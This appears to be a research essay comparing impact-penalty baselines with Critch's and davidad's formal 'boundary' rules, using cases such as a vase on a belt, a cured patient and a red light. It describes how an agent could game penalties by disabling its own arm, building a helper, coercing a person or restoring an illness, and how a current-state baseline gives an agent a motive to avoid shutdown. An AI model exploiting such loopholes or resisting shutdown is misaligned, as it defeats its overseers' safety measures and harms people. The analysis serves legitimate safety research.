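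Describing the world in coarser terms would not remove the problem, because weather conditions are already coarse and still shift. Lindner and colleagues see more promise in comparing probabilities than in comparing single histories. Designers would average over all outside disturbances and compare how likely each state is given the agent's actions with how likely it is given the baseline's. Rain next Tuesday is about equally likely in both cases, while a broken vase is not. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no working penalty that used this idea.

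### The future inaction baseline

The 2023 review by Naiff and Goel puts a "future inaction" baseline in third place after the starting state and the inaction baseline. It represents what would happen if the agent stopped acting now and never acted again. If $T_\varnothing$ stands for one step of the world with an idle agent, the baseline $\tau$ steps from now is

$$s^b_{t+\tau} = T_\varnothing^{\tau}(s_t).$$

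The designers compare this with $T_\varnothing^{\tau-1}\big(T(s_t, a_t)\big)$, the world in which the agent takes action $a_t$ and then idles for the rest of the window. The comparison combines the stepwise baseline with its rollouts, so it has the faults of both. A car that is about to enter a bend crashes in the baseline, and harm that occurs after $\tau$ steps is not penalized.

Naiff and Goel also discuss a variant in which the agent chooses a whole plan for the next $\tau$ steps and the designers compare its result with $\tau$ steps of idleness. Within that window, this is an inaction baseline, so an agent that opens a door has a reason to close it. When the window ends, the baseline resets to the current state of the world, so the agent has no reason to pull down a bridge that a town has relied on for years. They suggest that some short-term offsetting is desirable and that even the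 undesirable kind may not do much harm.

That seems right for doors, but it doesn't help with the vase on the belt, which the agent can take off and put back within a single window. The designer also has to choose a $\tau$ long enough for the wind to reach the other vase.

### Lowering the penalty without doing less harm

An agent can sometimes reduce its penalty by changing its own abilities. Stuart Armstrong wrote in reply to Krakovna's post that the stepwise penalty is inconsistent over time, so an agent may give up reward now to restrict its later choices.

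A made-up example shows how this happens. A robot has to walk down a corridor past a red button. The penalty uses attainable utility with one extra reward, which is 1 point for pressing the button, multiplied by 0.9 for each step the robot is away from it. The robot could get $0.9^7$, or about 0.48, from seven steps away and 0.9 from one step away. Both increases and decreases in this figure count as deviations, so with $\beta$ at 1, the robot is penalised about 0.42 on the approach and 0.42 on the way out, or 0.84 altogether. If it first disables the arm it would use to press the button, it is penalised 0.48 once. Its attainable reward then stays at zero, so the walk adds no further penalty. The robot was never going to press the button, so it disables its arm only to change the comparison used to calculate the penalty.

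The other baselines have the same weakness. With the inaction baseline, the hypothetical idle robot stays seven steps from the button, so the real robot does best by hobbling itself so that it always needs seven steps to reach the button. Armstrong traced the fault to deviation measures that depend on the best the agent could do, as relative reachability and attainable utility both do, so changing the baseline doesn't remove it.

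The agent can also build a second agent to do the work. According to *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a subagent completely undermines every impact measure that uses the stepwise baseline. Once the subagent exists, it keeps acting whether or not the first agent idles for a step, so the baseline includes its actions in the default. The inaction baseline is less vulnerable, provided that the deviation measure is based on features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, and not on what the agent itself could achieve. Naiff and Goel note that the helper could also be a person whom the agent has persuaded to do the work.

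Turner had earlier described a trade-off that arises when people do part of the damage. Suppose a machine pushes a vase to the left, and a man finds it there and decides to smash it. If the machine had done nothing, the man would have had no chance to break it. A plain comparison with inaction therefore penalizes the machine for the man's decision, and the machine can avoid such penalties by leaving people no decisions to make.

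Turner's alternative makes a new comparison every turn and excludes the effects that people themselves bring about. The machine then has no reason to block anyone, as it does under the plain comparison, which makes it responsible for what everybody does. But it can threaten the man until he breaks the vase without being penalised, because the alternative assumes that nobody can corrupt or coerce people. Turner came to doubt that any concise formula could distinguish a man who breaks a vase at gunpoint from one who decides to break it, without a judgement about which kinds of influence are acceptable. Critch tries to supply that judgement by defining a boundary violation as an influence that bypasses or overrides a system's own way of deciding.

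### Baselines proposed in 2025 and 2026

Tong and colleagues kept the stepwise baseline in 2025, but other recent work changes what counts as doing nothing. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) designs an agent that accepts correction and shutdown, with an attainable-utility penalty as one of its five goals. In this design, doing nothing leaves the world exactly as it was, so the baseline is the state just before the action. This baseline would help at the red light because the pedestrian is still alive in $s_1$, so the penalty would count the collision when it happened.

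Turner had considered a current-state baseline in the discussion of Krakovna's post. He liked it, but warned that it gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. The agent is on now and could stay on, so letting itself be switched off counts as a huge change. Nayebi guards against this by giving obedience and access to the off-switch more weight than low impact. But if other people also act during the step, their changes count too, and the agent would again have a motive to interfere.

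Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, borrows from insurance. Before an AI agent takes an action with outside effects, it must pay a toll for the extra risk,

$$c_t(a) = \rho_t\big(L^{a}\big) - \rho_t\big(L^{a^0}\big),$$

where $L^{a}$ is the eventual loss if the agent takes action $a$ and then follows a fixed policy, and $\rho_t$ measures how risky that loss is. The action $a^0$ is a safe default that a contract has matched to $a$ in advance. For sending an email the default is saving a draft, and for making a trade it is a simulated trade. The agent's operator can't pick a more flattering comparison afterwards.

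If the contract named braking as the default for driving on, this toll would penalize the agent for running the red light. The door case is harder because the system never rewards an agent for reducing risk. Closing the door earns nothing, so the agent will do it only if the contract names it as the default for walking away. Chen grants that the toll has no single correct value and is defined only once someone has chosen the default, the later policy, the risk measure and several other things.

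In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) also designate a baseline action for each state and assume that this action does no harm. They acknowledge that a baseline action is hard to specify in some domains.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* avoids offsetting by using the baseline as a minimum for performance. It counts an agent's performance as detrimental if people get less value than they would have if nobody had deployed the agent. An agent that rescues a vase and keeps it safe stays above that minimum, so it gains nothing under this standard by undoing the rescue. But "value" here means what the designers truly want, and designers who could write that down would hardly need an impact penalty.

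None of this work provides the baseline that Lindner and colleagues called for. Chen's approach and Overman and Bayati's both leave people to choose a safe default for each kind of situation, which is much of the case-by-case work that a general penalty would have avoided.

### Tests for a rival rule

A rule that replaces the impact penalty should have to handle the cases that defeated the baselines. Under such a rule, the agent should:

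- leave the sushi for the person who is about to eat it;
- keep the rescued vase off the belt;
- close the door it opened on its way to the store;
- brake at the red light, even though its own acceleration made the collision the default;
- steer round the bend, and still answer for any car it scrapes;
- remain free to walk about, even though its movements alter the weather;
- gain nothing by disabling its own arm, building a helper or forcing a person to do the damage;
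- let people switch it off.

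## How would a boundary violation be measured?

These tests of the non-violation rule require a way to tell when a violation has happened. Critch measures leaks through a boundary in bits of information. davidad measures them by how much worse a simple model of the person becomes at predicting what happens next. The two measures often give the same result, but they can differ even in a simple case such as a very loud noise.

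### Four parts of the world

Critch's definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* starts from the whole world. Let $W_t$ be its complete state at time $t$, with no detail left out. The world is a Markov chain, which means that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one. Critch splits the state into four parts,

$$W_t \leftrightarrow (V_t, A_t, P_t, E_t).$$

$V$ is the interior, or viscera, of the living system. $A$ is the active boundary, the boundary features that the interior mainly controls, such as the muscles of a hand. $P$ is the passive boundary, the boundary features that the environment mainly controls, such as the light falling on a retina. $E$ is the environment. Every fact about the world belongs to exactly one of the four parts, but the parts are sets of features and don't have to occupy separate places.

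Each of the four parts could in principle affect any part, including itself, at the next step, which makes sixteen possible causal arrows. A perfect boundary lacks four of them. The environment has no arrow to the interior or to the system's actions, so it can affect them only through perception. The interior has no arrow to the environment or to the system's perceptions, so it can affect them only through action. For example, a lamp affects the brain by changing what is on the retina, and the brain moves a cup by moving the hand.

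Critch describes a boundary as an approximate directed Markov blanket. In statistics, a Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so that anyone who knows the blanket's values learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside. Critch's blanket is directed because it has separate channels for influence going in and out, and approximate because some influence bypasses those channels in real boundaries.

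Scott Garrabrant doubted that every boundary feature belongs to one channel, because both sides, or neither, seem to control some features. Critch replied that one could calculate each side's share of control with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, and then assign the feature to the side with the larger share.

Another difficulty is choosing the length of a time step. Critch's model has no direct arrows between the environment and the interior, and whether they can be left out depends on this length, although Critch thinks it isn't crucial. If a step lasts an hour, a remark made at the start will have passed through the listener's ears and changed their mind by the end. The model would then need an arrow straight from the environment to the interior, and ordinary conversation would look like a leak. The steps have to be short enough for a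 perception to reach the boundary in one step and the brain in a later one. davidad considers a single clock for the whole world clearly inadequate and would prefer to record only which events can affect which others.

### Infiltration

Critch measures the inward leak as

$$\mathrm{Infil} = \operatorname*{Agg}_{t \ge 0}\; I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1});\, E_t \,\big|\, V_t, A_t, P_t\big).$$

Here $I$ is conditional mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the present environment would improve a prediction of the next interior and action if the present interior, action and perception were already known. $\mathrm{Agg}$ combines the values across all time steps, for example by taking their average or maximum. Exfiltration is the same quantity for information that leaks outward without passing through the system's actions, and is closer to a measure of lost privacy.

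To illustrate the formula with a made-up example, suppose the interior is a single bit and the environment is another bit, which is reset by a fair coin flip at every step. With probability $1-e$ the interior keeps its value, and with probability $e$ it copies the environment's bit directly. The example leaves out perceptions and actions.

An observer who knows only the interior bit expects it to change with probability $e/2$, because a copied bit differs from the old one half the time. The observer's uncertainty is $h(e/2)$, where

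$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

is the binary entropy, the uncertainty in bits about an event of probability $p$. An observer who also knows the environment's bit has no uncertainty when the two bits match, since the interior then stays the same either way. When they differ, the uncertainty is $h(e)$. They differ half the time, so the average is $h(e)/2$. Infiltration is the difference between the two observers:

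$$\mathrm{Infil} = h(e/2) - \tfrac{1}{2}h(e).$$

If $e$ is 0.2, this comes to 0.469 − 0.361, or about 0.108 bits per step. If $e$ is 0, there is no infiltration. If $e$ is 1, the environment overwrites the interior every time and infiltration is 1 bit, the most that a one-bit interior can receive. These figures depend on the coin being fair.

The choice of $\mathrm{Agg}$ matters too. If the environment overwrites the bit on one step in a thousand and otherwise leaves it alone, the maximum is 1 bit but the average is 0.001 bits. A single stabbing would barely affect the average over a long life, so a safety rule would do better with something closer to the maximum.

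Now suppose instead that the system's eyes register the environment's bit and the interior always copies what they register. The environment controls the interior completely, after a short delay, but infiltration is zero because $V_{t+1}$ can be predicted from $P_t$ alone, and knowing $E_t$ adds nothing. The formula measures influence that bypasses perception and puts no limit on influence that passes through it, so someone who swindles people only by talking to them may cause no infiltration.

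### Decision rules and permitted crossings

Critch models a living system's decisions with a decision rule $r$, which takes the present $V$, $A$ and $P$, but not $E$, and gives probabilities for the next $V$ and $A$. The rule could be a neural network or a procedure that picks the first acceptable option. Only its accuracy in predicting what the system will do matters, so it doesn't have to describe an ideal reasoner and may, for example, describe a compulsive gambler very accurately.

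The description error is a number for how badly $r$ predicts, and is zero only when the rule gives the true probabilities. Critch offers two ways to calculate it without choosing between them. One is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to shift to turn one distribution into the other. The other is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures the average extra surprise of someone who relies on the rule instead of the truth. With this second choice the error at each step splits exactly in two:

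$$\mathrm{DErr}(r) = I\big((V_{t+1}, A_{t+1}); E_t \,\big|\, V_t, A_t, P_t\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, r)\big].$$

The first term is that step's infiltration. In the second term, $p$ is the best possible prediction from $V$, $A$ and $P$ alone, so the term measures how much worse $r$ is than that prediction. In the one-bit example with $e$ at 0.2, the best rule that doesn't use the environment gives the bit a 10% chance of changing, and its error is 0.108 bits. A rule that puts the chance at 5% adds about 0.030 bits of error, for a total of 0.138.

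A small description error therefore guarantees that little is leaking in, but a large one may only mean that the model of the person is poor. Critch calls a rule a good fit over a period if its combined error over that period is small. This requires the boundary to stay fairly intact and the system to avoid choices that would stop the rule from describing it later.

Critch's distinction between a permitted crossing and a violation also relies on the decision rule. In his example, two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, exchange DNA. Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule running, and that rule leads Bailey to open its membrane too. A needle that forced the same DNA through a closed membrane would override the rule.

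Infiltration alone can't distinguish the exchange from the needle. In both cases, unless Bailey perceives the DNA before it enters, the next state of Bailey's interior depends on which DNA was outside, and the number of bits could be identical. This is a problem for Chris Lakin's simpler proposal, in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"*, to use infiltration itself as the measure of how far something has pierced a boundary. On that measure, two consenting paramecia may violate each other. Critch's version gives the better answer, but he states the test in words and offers no formula for "in accordance with".

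One reader of Lakin's post asked about viruses, which a cell generally lets in through its membrane, as it does nutrients. The reader couldn't see how to tell the two apart without mentioning what the cell would prefer. One possible answer is to check whether the cell's old decision rule still fits its behavior. The rule still fits a cell that has absorbed sugar, but it fails for one that has absorbed a virus and started producing more. This failure appears only after the crossing, like the breakage of the vase that the agent put on the belt, so a test applied only at the moment of entry would miss it.

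### Piercing as extra prediction error

davidad gave a different definition in a reply to that post. The boundary, as he sees it, does not divide physical space. It divides a causal model that leaves out most physical detail, and in which a person might have perceptions, beliefs and intentions but no individual molecules. To pierce the boundary is to cause this model to predict less well than it would have otherwise. The standard of comparison is the best model with the same parts that also allows causal arrows across the boundary. In symbols that are not davidad's own, an action $a$ produces a gap

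$$G(a) = \mathrm{Err}_{\text{with boundary}}(a) - \mathrm{Err}_{\text{without boundary}}(a),$$

and it pierces the boundary if it makes the gap larger.

The subtraction removes prediction errors that have nothing to do with leaks. If a man chooses his lunch by a mental coin toss, neither model can predict the choice. Their errors cancel, as they should, because nobody has crossed his boundary.

This definition also assigns responsibility, which infiltration does not. In the one-bit interior, suppose that germs and draughts already keep $e$ at 0.2, and an AI then switches on a machine that raises it to 0.5. Total infiltration is now about 0.311 bits per step, but 0.108 bits would have leaked in anyway. If designers measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and use the best model of each kind, the AI is responsible for the increase of 0.203 bits. Calculating that increase requires a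 claim about what would have happened without the machine.

The more important difference is the level of detail. Lakin's reader had asked whether distracting somebody by speaking counts as piercing. davidad answered that it probably doesn't. Sound is physical contact, but ordinary speech reaches a person through hearing, which the model already includes. If someone says that a bridge is closed and the listener takes another road, a model that includes what the listener heard can predict the detour.

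A blast loud enough to injure the ear, however, pierces the boundary, because a model with an extra arrow from the air outside to the inner ear would predict the injury better. The model without that arrow represents sounds as things that people hear and think about, so it can't predict torn tissue. davidad applies the same reasoning to any sound that causes internal changes that don't make sense as mental states, or that exceeds the range of conditions the boundary normally handles.

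Critch's infiltration formula may give zero for the damage from the blast, because the damage arrives through the perceptual channel. His variables contain every physical detail, so the passive boundary includes the violent motion of the eardrum. Anyone who knows that motion can predict the injury without also knowing what caused the explosion. A safety rule clearly needs davidad's answer, that the blast is a violation, but that answer depends on somebody having chosen a model in which the ear is for hearing.

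*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, explains why that choice needs care. It criticises the work of the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his followers, who use Markov blankets to mark where organisms and minds end. The paper distinguishes "Pearl blankets", which are features of a scientist's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries in the world. The success of Pearl blankets in statistics doesn't show that Friston blankets exist, which would take further assumptions about reality. davidad's boundary is part of a model, while Critch wants his to be a real feature of the world and makes the further assumption that living systems make decisions that keep them going as decision-makers.

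Persuasion is hard to handle with either measure. In his reply, davidad accepted that an advertisement that works in familiar ways does not pierce a boundary, while one with unprecedented influence over people would. He called this a weak point, because familiar advertising is already quite harmful. One remedy he suggested was to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all. Supervisory AIs of human-level ability would check each proposed action and reject any they could interpret as a message. A reader answered that the ban was probably not an option, because countries were already using such systems against each other in economic competition.

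### The hopping grasshopper

Both measures work only if someone can specify which variables make up the person. In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023), the alignment researcher Abram Demski presented an argument by Sam Eisenstat that a Markov blanket can't pick out these variables for anything that moves in response to its surroundings.

Suppose a grasshopper will hop left or right depending on where a shadow falls, and the model's variables are the physical properties of small regions of space at particular moments. A blanket is a fixed set of these variables, so it must be the same whichever way the grasshopper hops. A blanket that encloses both landing places also encloses empty air, while one that encloses only the regions where the grasshopper is certain to be no longer encloses it after the first hop.

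A Markov blanket is defined by the model's probabilities before anyone observes the variables, so waiting to see which way the grasshopper goes doesn't help. Once an observer knows the value of every variable, there is nothing left to learn, and every set of variables is trivially a blanket. The modeller could instead start with a variable that stands for the grasshopper wherever it is, but Demski argued that the modeller has then already found the grasshopper and doesn't need a blanket to find it.

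Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, had met a similar difficulty in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. A pattern called a glider travels across the grid, so no fixed set of cells is the glider. They therefore treated agents as patterns spread over space and time. By their definition, an agent acts if another agent could have occupied the same cells in the same surroundings and then differed at the next step, either in the contents of its cells or in which cells it occupied. Biehl and Polani could easily write information measures for actions that change the contents, but nobody had yet done so for actions that change which cells the agent occupies, such as the grasshopper's hop.

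John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied to Demski that the argument works only against blankets made by cutting a graph of physical variables in two. A Markov blanket can consist of any quantities that make the inside and the outside independent. "The temperature of the grasshopper's surface" is such a quantity, and it has a value wherever the grasshopper lands. Demski accepted this. The post now opens with a note that the argument unnecessarily assumed the blanket must relate neatly to a causal model, and its title now includes the words "Unless they're non-causal".

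This reply works for Critch's definition. Another reader of Demski's post noted that Critch calculates the boundary from the state of the whole world, so the boundary can move with the grasshopper. The infiltration formula needs only variables and their probabilities, so designers could in principle apply it to a hopping animal.

Critch still has a problem after the retraction, because he wants the boundary to have inputs and outputs. As Demski pointed out, those causal properties are hard to recover once the variables no longer correspond to a causal graph. For example, someone has to decide which of the four parts contains the grasshopper's position. A gust that blows the grasshopper sideways may count as infiltration if the position belongs to the interior, but it only changes the grasshopper's surroundings if the position belongs to the environment.

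Demski's complaint that one must already have found the grasshopper to identify its boundary matters less for a safety rule than for a theory of what agents are, because designers who want to protect people can start from a model that already contains people. davidad also expects humans to help build the AI's catalogue of what exists. But the AI would still have to work out which parts of the physical world belong to each person as they move, eat and breathe.

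### Programs that look for boundaries

Some recent programs try to find moving boundaries in data. The one in Beck and Ramstead's *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) labels every small element of a system as inside, boundary or outside, and the labels can change over time. An element can't go from inside to outside without first belonging to the boundary. Because a system contains an enormous number of possible boundaries, the program is designed to favor those that give the simplest description of the whole system.

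One test of the program used a simulated burning fuse. Critics had cited flames as things without a Markov blanket, because no piece of the fuse stays part of the flame for long. The program labelled the burning zone as the object, its front and back edges as the boundary, and the rest of the fuse as the environment. When the flame went out, the object disappeared. Some runs produced less sensible labels, such as treating the burnt part of the fuse as the object, but these scored lower.

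The results for Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that knock against one another, were more ambiguous. An older method with fixed blankets always found one object centred on the middle ball. The new program most often labelled the swinging balls as the object and the still ones as the environment, with a boundary that appeared only briefly around collisions. Its second most common labelling treated the still balls as the boundary between the left side and the right. Both descriptions are reasonable, but they put the boundary in different places, so the same knock could be a leak under one and an ordinary interaction under the other.

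In a simulated cell, the program gave the membrane one label while it was simple and another after it had grown whip-like arms. That is reasonable for sorting shapes, but a program that treats a changed body as a new object can't detect a violation of the old one. Beck and Ramstead also warn against using their version for prediction, because it treats all nonlinear effects as noise and lets the labels drift when no data come in. This is a problem for measuring description error or davidad's gap, since both require good predictions.

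In *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, Zarncke (2025) proposes defining boundaries over quantities that stay the same as an agent moves, with a small leak, $\varepsilon$, allowed. Zarncke's working program is simpler. It groups variables that share information and tests whether each group is shielded from the rest up to $\varepsilon$. If the test fails, it tries again with fewer groups. In simulations of very simple agents, the program soon merged agents that interacted or shared resources. It also treated several separate solar panels as one agent because they all responded to the sun in the same way. Zarncke doesn't claim that the method can find agents in real-world data yet. It needs detailed measurements of what happens inside each agent, which aren't available for people.

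## Does a ban on boundary violations stop an agent undoing its work?

With the inaction baseline, an agent puts the rescued vase back on the belt because it is penalized for as long as the vase stays whole. A ban on boundary violations removes that motive only if designers count violations the right way. Nobody seems to have published an offsetting test of the ban, so its results have to be inferred from Critch's and davidad's definitions. Case analyses without a named author are inferences of this kind, and their numbers are made up.

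### The vase on the belt

A vase has no interior in Critch's sense, so an agent that takes it off the conveyor belt violates nobody's boundary. The agent collects its reward and never incurs a penalty, so it has none to avoid by putting the vase back.

That test world contains no people, so no action in it could violate a boundary. The non-violation rule passes the test because it doesn't apply there, and an agent under the rule would learn whatever an agent with no penalty learns.

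But the rule doesn't forbid the agent from putting the vase back either. Suppose the designers carelessly reward the agent every time a vase comes off the belt. The agent can then put the same vase back and remove it again for as long as the belt runs, with some risk of dropping it each time. The rule would forbid this only if the vase belonged to somebody and the designers treated property as part of the owner's boundary.

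### The cured patient

The test is harder when the task changes something inside a protected agent. Suppose a patient with a chronic illness asks an AI for a cure, and the AI injects a permanent one.

Designers could score violations by comparing the patient each day with how he would have been without the AI. This is an inaction baseline for one person, though it seems natural if a violation is a disturbance of the interior. Suppose each day that his body differs from how it would have been untreated counts as 1, and the safety specification allows a total of 10 over 100 days. An AI that cures him at the start and leaves him well scores 100, which is over the limit. If it restores the illness after ten days, it scores 10 and complies. A limit of zero would forbid it from curing him at all.

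*Low impact*, an article on the AI alignment site Arbital, describes the same fault on a larger scale. In its example, an AI has to cure cancer while changing the world as little as possible, so it cures cancer and then acts to keep the yearly number of deaths the same as before.

Designers could instead judge each act once, when the AI performs it. The needle crosses the patient's skin, but he chose to let it in, so on Critch's definition the crossing is permitted and is not a violation. On later days the AI does nothing to him, so there is nothing to judge, however much his life has changed. To bring the illness back, the AI would have to cross his boundary again without permission, which the ban forbids. The stepwise baseline only adds a penalty on top of the ban, and a large enough reward could outweigh that penalty.

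Consent and the judging of acts contribute different things, as the four possible combinations show.

| | Consent makes no difference | Consent permits a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Score every day's difference | The AI may not cure, or cures and then restores the illness | The AI may cure, but differences the patient didn't agree to still add up |
| Judge each act once | The AI may not cure | The AI may cure and may not restore the illness |

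The lower left cell is the surgeon's problem from *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, where a protector that ignores consent blocks the operation. In the upper right cell, the patient agreed to lose his illness, but perhaps not to everything that followed, such as a back injury from a job his illness had kept him from holding. If those later effects count as violations, the AI still has a motive to make him ill. If the designers exempt everything that follows from the cure, they also exempt its dangerous side effects.

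*Low impact* explains why such an exemption allows too much, using the example of an AI that has to paint all cars pink. People should be free to notice the new colour, so the designers exempt whatever follows from the finished job. But if the AI used pink nanomachines that go on copying themselves and eat some bystanders, the exemption covers that too. The article calls for a way to separate these consequences without judging which are good, and argues that a generic impact measure probably could not do it.

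A boundary rule separates the two cases fairly well, because the nanomachines enter people's bodies without permission, whereas people notice the colour through their eyes. It also classifies the article's other examples correctly. Radioactivity from a badly closed nuclear plant is a violation because it gets into people's bodies, but the fall in hospital incomes after a cancer cure is not. Somebody still has to make a value judgement about which agents to protect.

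An AI can also undo a cure by neglect, for example by no longer supplying a daily dose that keeps the illness from returning. In the discussion of Lakin's post on agent membranes, davidad was definite that leaving out a beneficial action does not pierce a boundary. A reader asked whhe was sure this held even when the action would stop a disease from violating the boundary. On davidad's view, the rule gives the AI no motive to stop the doses, but it doesn't require the AI to continue them. This could harm a patient who gave up another treatment because he was relying on this one.

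### Damage after the violation

Some offsetting is good, and a bare ban handles it badly. An agent that obeyed the ban perfectly would never have a violation to repair, but real machines make mistakes. Suppose a hotel's robot porter enters the wrong room and takes a guest's suitcase to the basement. The ban forbade taking the suitcase, but leaving it in the basement requires no further act against the guest, so an agent that only has to avoid new violations has no reason to return it. The stepwise baseline has the same defect. Read literally, the ban even hinders the repair, because the robot would have to enter the room again without permission.

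A worse case is a household robot that goes shopping and leaves the front door open, and burglars walk in. With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the robot would at least have been penalized when it opened the door. The non-violation rule never penalizes it, because it was the burglars who violated the owner's boundary.

Critch's idea of scoped permission, from his electrician example, offers a solution. The owner let the robot use the door for a shopping trip but did not agree to leave the house open, so the robot exceeds its permission if it walks away without closing the door. The designers would have to judge the whole trip to detect this, because turning the handle was itself permitted.

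### What a duty of repair would restore

Designers could add a separate duty to repair violations. The political philosopher Robert Nozick examines such a duty between people in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He pictures a line around each person that marks off an area in "moral space", and asks whether others must stay outside it or may cross if they compensate the person. His question applies only to crossings without consent, since "voluntary consent opens the border for crossings".

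Nozick defines full compensation by a comparison. Let $u(a, c)$ be the victim's well-being if act $a$ takes place and she receives $c$. Compensation for a crossing is full when

$$u(\text{crossing}, c) \;\ge\; u(\text{no crossing}, 0).$$

The right-hand side describes how she would have fared if the other person had not crossed her boundary. This is an inaction baseline for a single act, so a duty of repair brings back the kind of comparison that the ban seemed to avoid.

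Nozick admits that he is ignoring the general problems with this comparison. He also leaves open whether, if the victim's position was already getting worse or better, the baseline is "where he was heading or where he was then". The answer changes what the robot owes for the suitcase. Suppose it contained a camera that the guest was about to sell for $500, and the price has dropped to $300 by the time the robot returns it. Returning the camera restores her belongings but leaves her $200 worse off than if the robot had stayed out of her room. Suppose instead that an airline would have lost the suitcase the next day. If the baseline is where she was heading, the robot may owe her almost nothing, which few hotel guests would accept.

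The victim's response also matters, since she might have limited her loss by borrowing a camera to show the buyer. Nozick tentatively sets compensation at what a reasonably prudent person would have lost, so the baseline depends on a standard of prudence as well as a prediction. He also notes that judging compensation at the time it is paid would encourage crossings, because victims recover over time. This rule would give a robot a reason to delay compensating its victim.

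An agent must also not be free to violate boundaries as long as it repairs the harm. Nozick imagines a stranger who announces that he may break your arm next month and will pay you $2,000 if he does. Even if that sum fully covers the injury, you would spend the month in fear, and so would other people who heard about the arrangement and received nothing. Allowing violations in exchange for full compensation is also unfair, because the violator keeps the whole gain from the exchange. If the hotel gained $1,000 from using the guest's camera and she would have lent it for $100, it could take the camera, pay her $100 and keep the other $900.

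He doesn't conclude that every crossing without consent should be punished. If people could be punished for accidents, they could never be sure that good intentions would protect them. That worry doesn't apply directly to a robot, but a robot porter penalized for every mistake might refuse to carry suitcases.

A penalty that keeps the violation and the repair separate would meet most of these points. At each step the agent could pay

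$$F v_t + \beta D_t,$$

where $v_t$ is the number of new violations it commits, $F$ is a large fixed charge that it never gets back, and $D_t$ is the damage from its own past violations that it hasn't yet made good. With $F$ at 100, $\beta$ at 1 and damage of 5 a day, a robot that keeps the suitcase for 20 days pays 200. If it returns the suitcase after two days it pays 110, and if it never takes the suitcase it pays nothing. It therefore has a reason to repair the damage, and no reason to cause damage in order to repair it. The cured patient stays well because a permitted crossing adds nothing to either term.

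Under an absolute ban, no reward could justify a new violation, and the second term would guide the agent only after a mistake. But somebody still has to calculate $D_t$, which requires answering Nozick's question. The robot could also lower $D_t$ by pressuring the guest to say that she doesn't mind.

### When a moving car breaks the rule

In the red light example, an agent pulls away from A and will hit a pedestrian with its car unless it later brakes. It is not obvious whether the agent breaks the non-violation rule by pulling away or by failing to brake.

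Suppose the designers count a violation when the agent acts, and predict the result with an inaction rollout, which assumes the agent does nothing afterwards. Pulling away is then a violation, because an idle agent would let the car roll on into the pedestrian. The ban keeps the agent from leaving A, even though it could easily stop in time. If it leaves because it failed to notice the pedestrian, the collision becomes the default outcome, so the agent again has no reason to brake.

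The designers could base the prediction on what the agent actually intends to do, as Lindner and colleagues suggested for rollouts in general. An agent that plans to brake would then be allowed to pull away. But suppose it changes its plan on the road and does nothing. If an omission can't be a violation, the agent has killed a pedestrian without breaking the rule at any step. davidad was speaking of beneficial actions, and braking to avoid hitting a pedestrian hardly counts as one, but designers would still have to write that distinction into the rule.

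Counting the violation when the car hits the pedestrian works better. The agent may pull away, and it must brake because only braking prevents the collision. A ban that applies only at the moment of impact comes too late, so the agent has to stay out of any state from which it can no longer avoid a violation. A car travelling at 20 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs $20^2/(2 \times 8) = 25$ metres to stop. If the pedestrian is 40 metres ahead, the agent can continue at that speed for another 15 metres, or three quarters of a second. After that, a collision is unavoidable unless the pedestrian moves, so the agent has in effect broken the rule.

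This method counts an outcome, as daily scoring of the patient did, but it doesn't reintroduce offsetting, because a collision is a single event that nothing the agent does later can remove from the count. The patient's health is a lasting condition, so a score that tracks it falls when the AI restores the illness.

The harder problem is risk. A car trip that will probably harm nobody still might, and a ban on every chance of a violation would keep the car parked. Nozick lists three ways to treat a risky act:

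- forbid and punish it, even if it turns out to cross nobody's boundary;
- permit it if the person who acts compensates those whose boundaries are actually crossed;
- permit it if the person who acts compensates everybody exposed to the risk.

The first and third apply at the time of the act, and the second at the time of the outcome. The second is much cheaper to run, but it works badly for deaths, since nobody can compensate the dead. The third would be the fairest, but assessing and compensating every small risk would be enormously expensive.

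One possible compromise is to say that an act violates a boundary if the probability of harm multiplied by its size exceeds some threshold. Nozick points out that this fits badly with a tradition in which stealing a penny violates somebody's rights. If a death counts as a loss of $10 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone has an expected loss of one cent. A threshold low enough to forbid the theft would therefore forbid much ordinary driving, and Nozick knew of no principled way to set the threshold.

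Small risks also add up. An agent that makes 10,000 trips, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of injuring someone, has about a 9.5% chance of injuring at least one person, even if every trip passes a test applied to single acts. Nozick saw this problem in the combined risks that many people impose. Stewart argues more generally in *Ethical Non-Closure Under Agentification* (2026) that ethical properties that hold for each of an AI agent's actions need not hold for the whole sequence.

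davidad's Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis is better placed to catch such accumulation. As quoted in Lakin's post on a bare-bones morality, it concerns features of whole finite histories of the world, and none of these features can rise above zero. An AI therefore can't build up credit on a feature by doing good and then spend it on a violation. But the hypothesis leaves open what the features measure. If they add up crossings, the cured patient is safe. If they add up the days on which somebody's interior differs from what it would have been, the AI has a reason to make him ill again.

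### Scope, acts and consent

The patient and vase examples show that the rule prevents bad offsetting by penalizing each change only once. A rule that scores the patient every day still rewards the AI for restoring his illness, even though its scope is narrow enough to ignore vases and forests. The stepwise baseline has a very wide scope and makes no allowance for consent, yet it does not lead the AI to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues attribute this to the single penalty. The non-violation rule works for the patient for the same reason, so on this point boundaries add little to what impact measures could already do.

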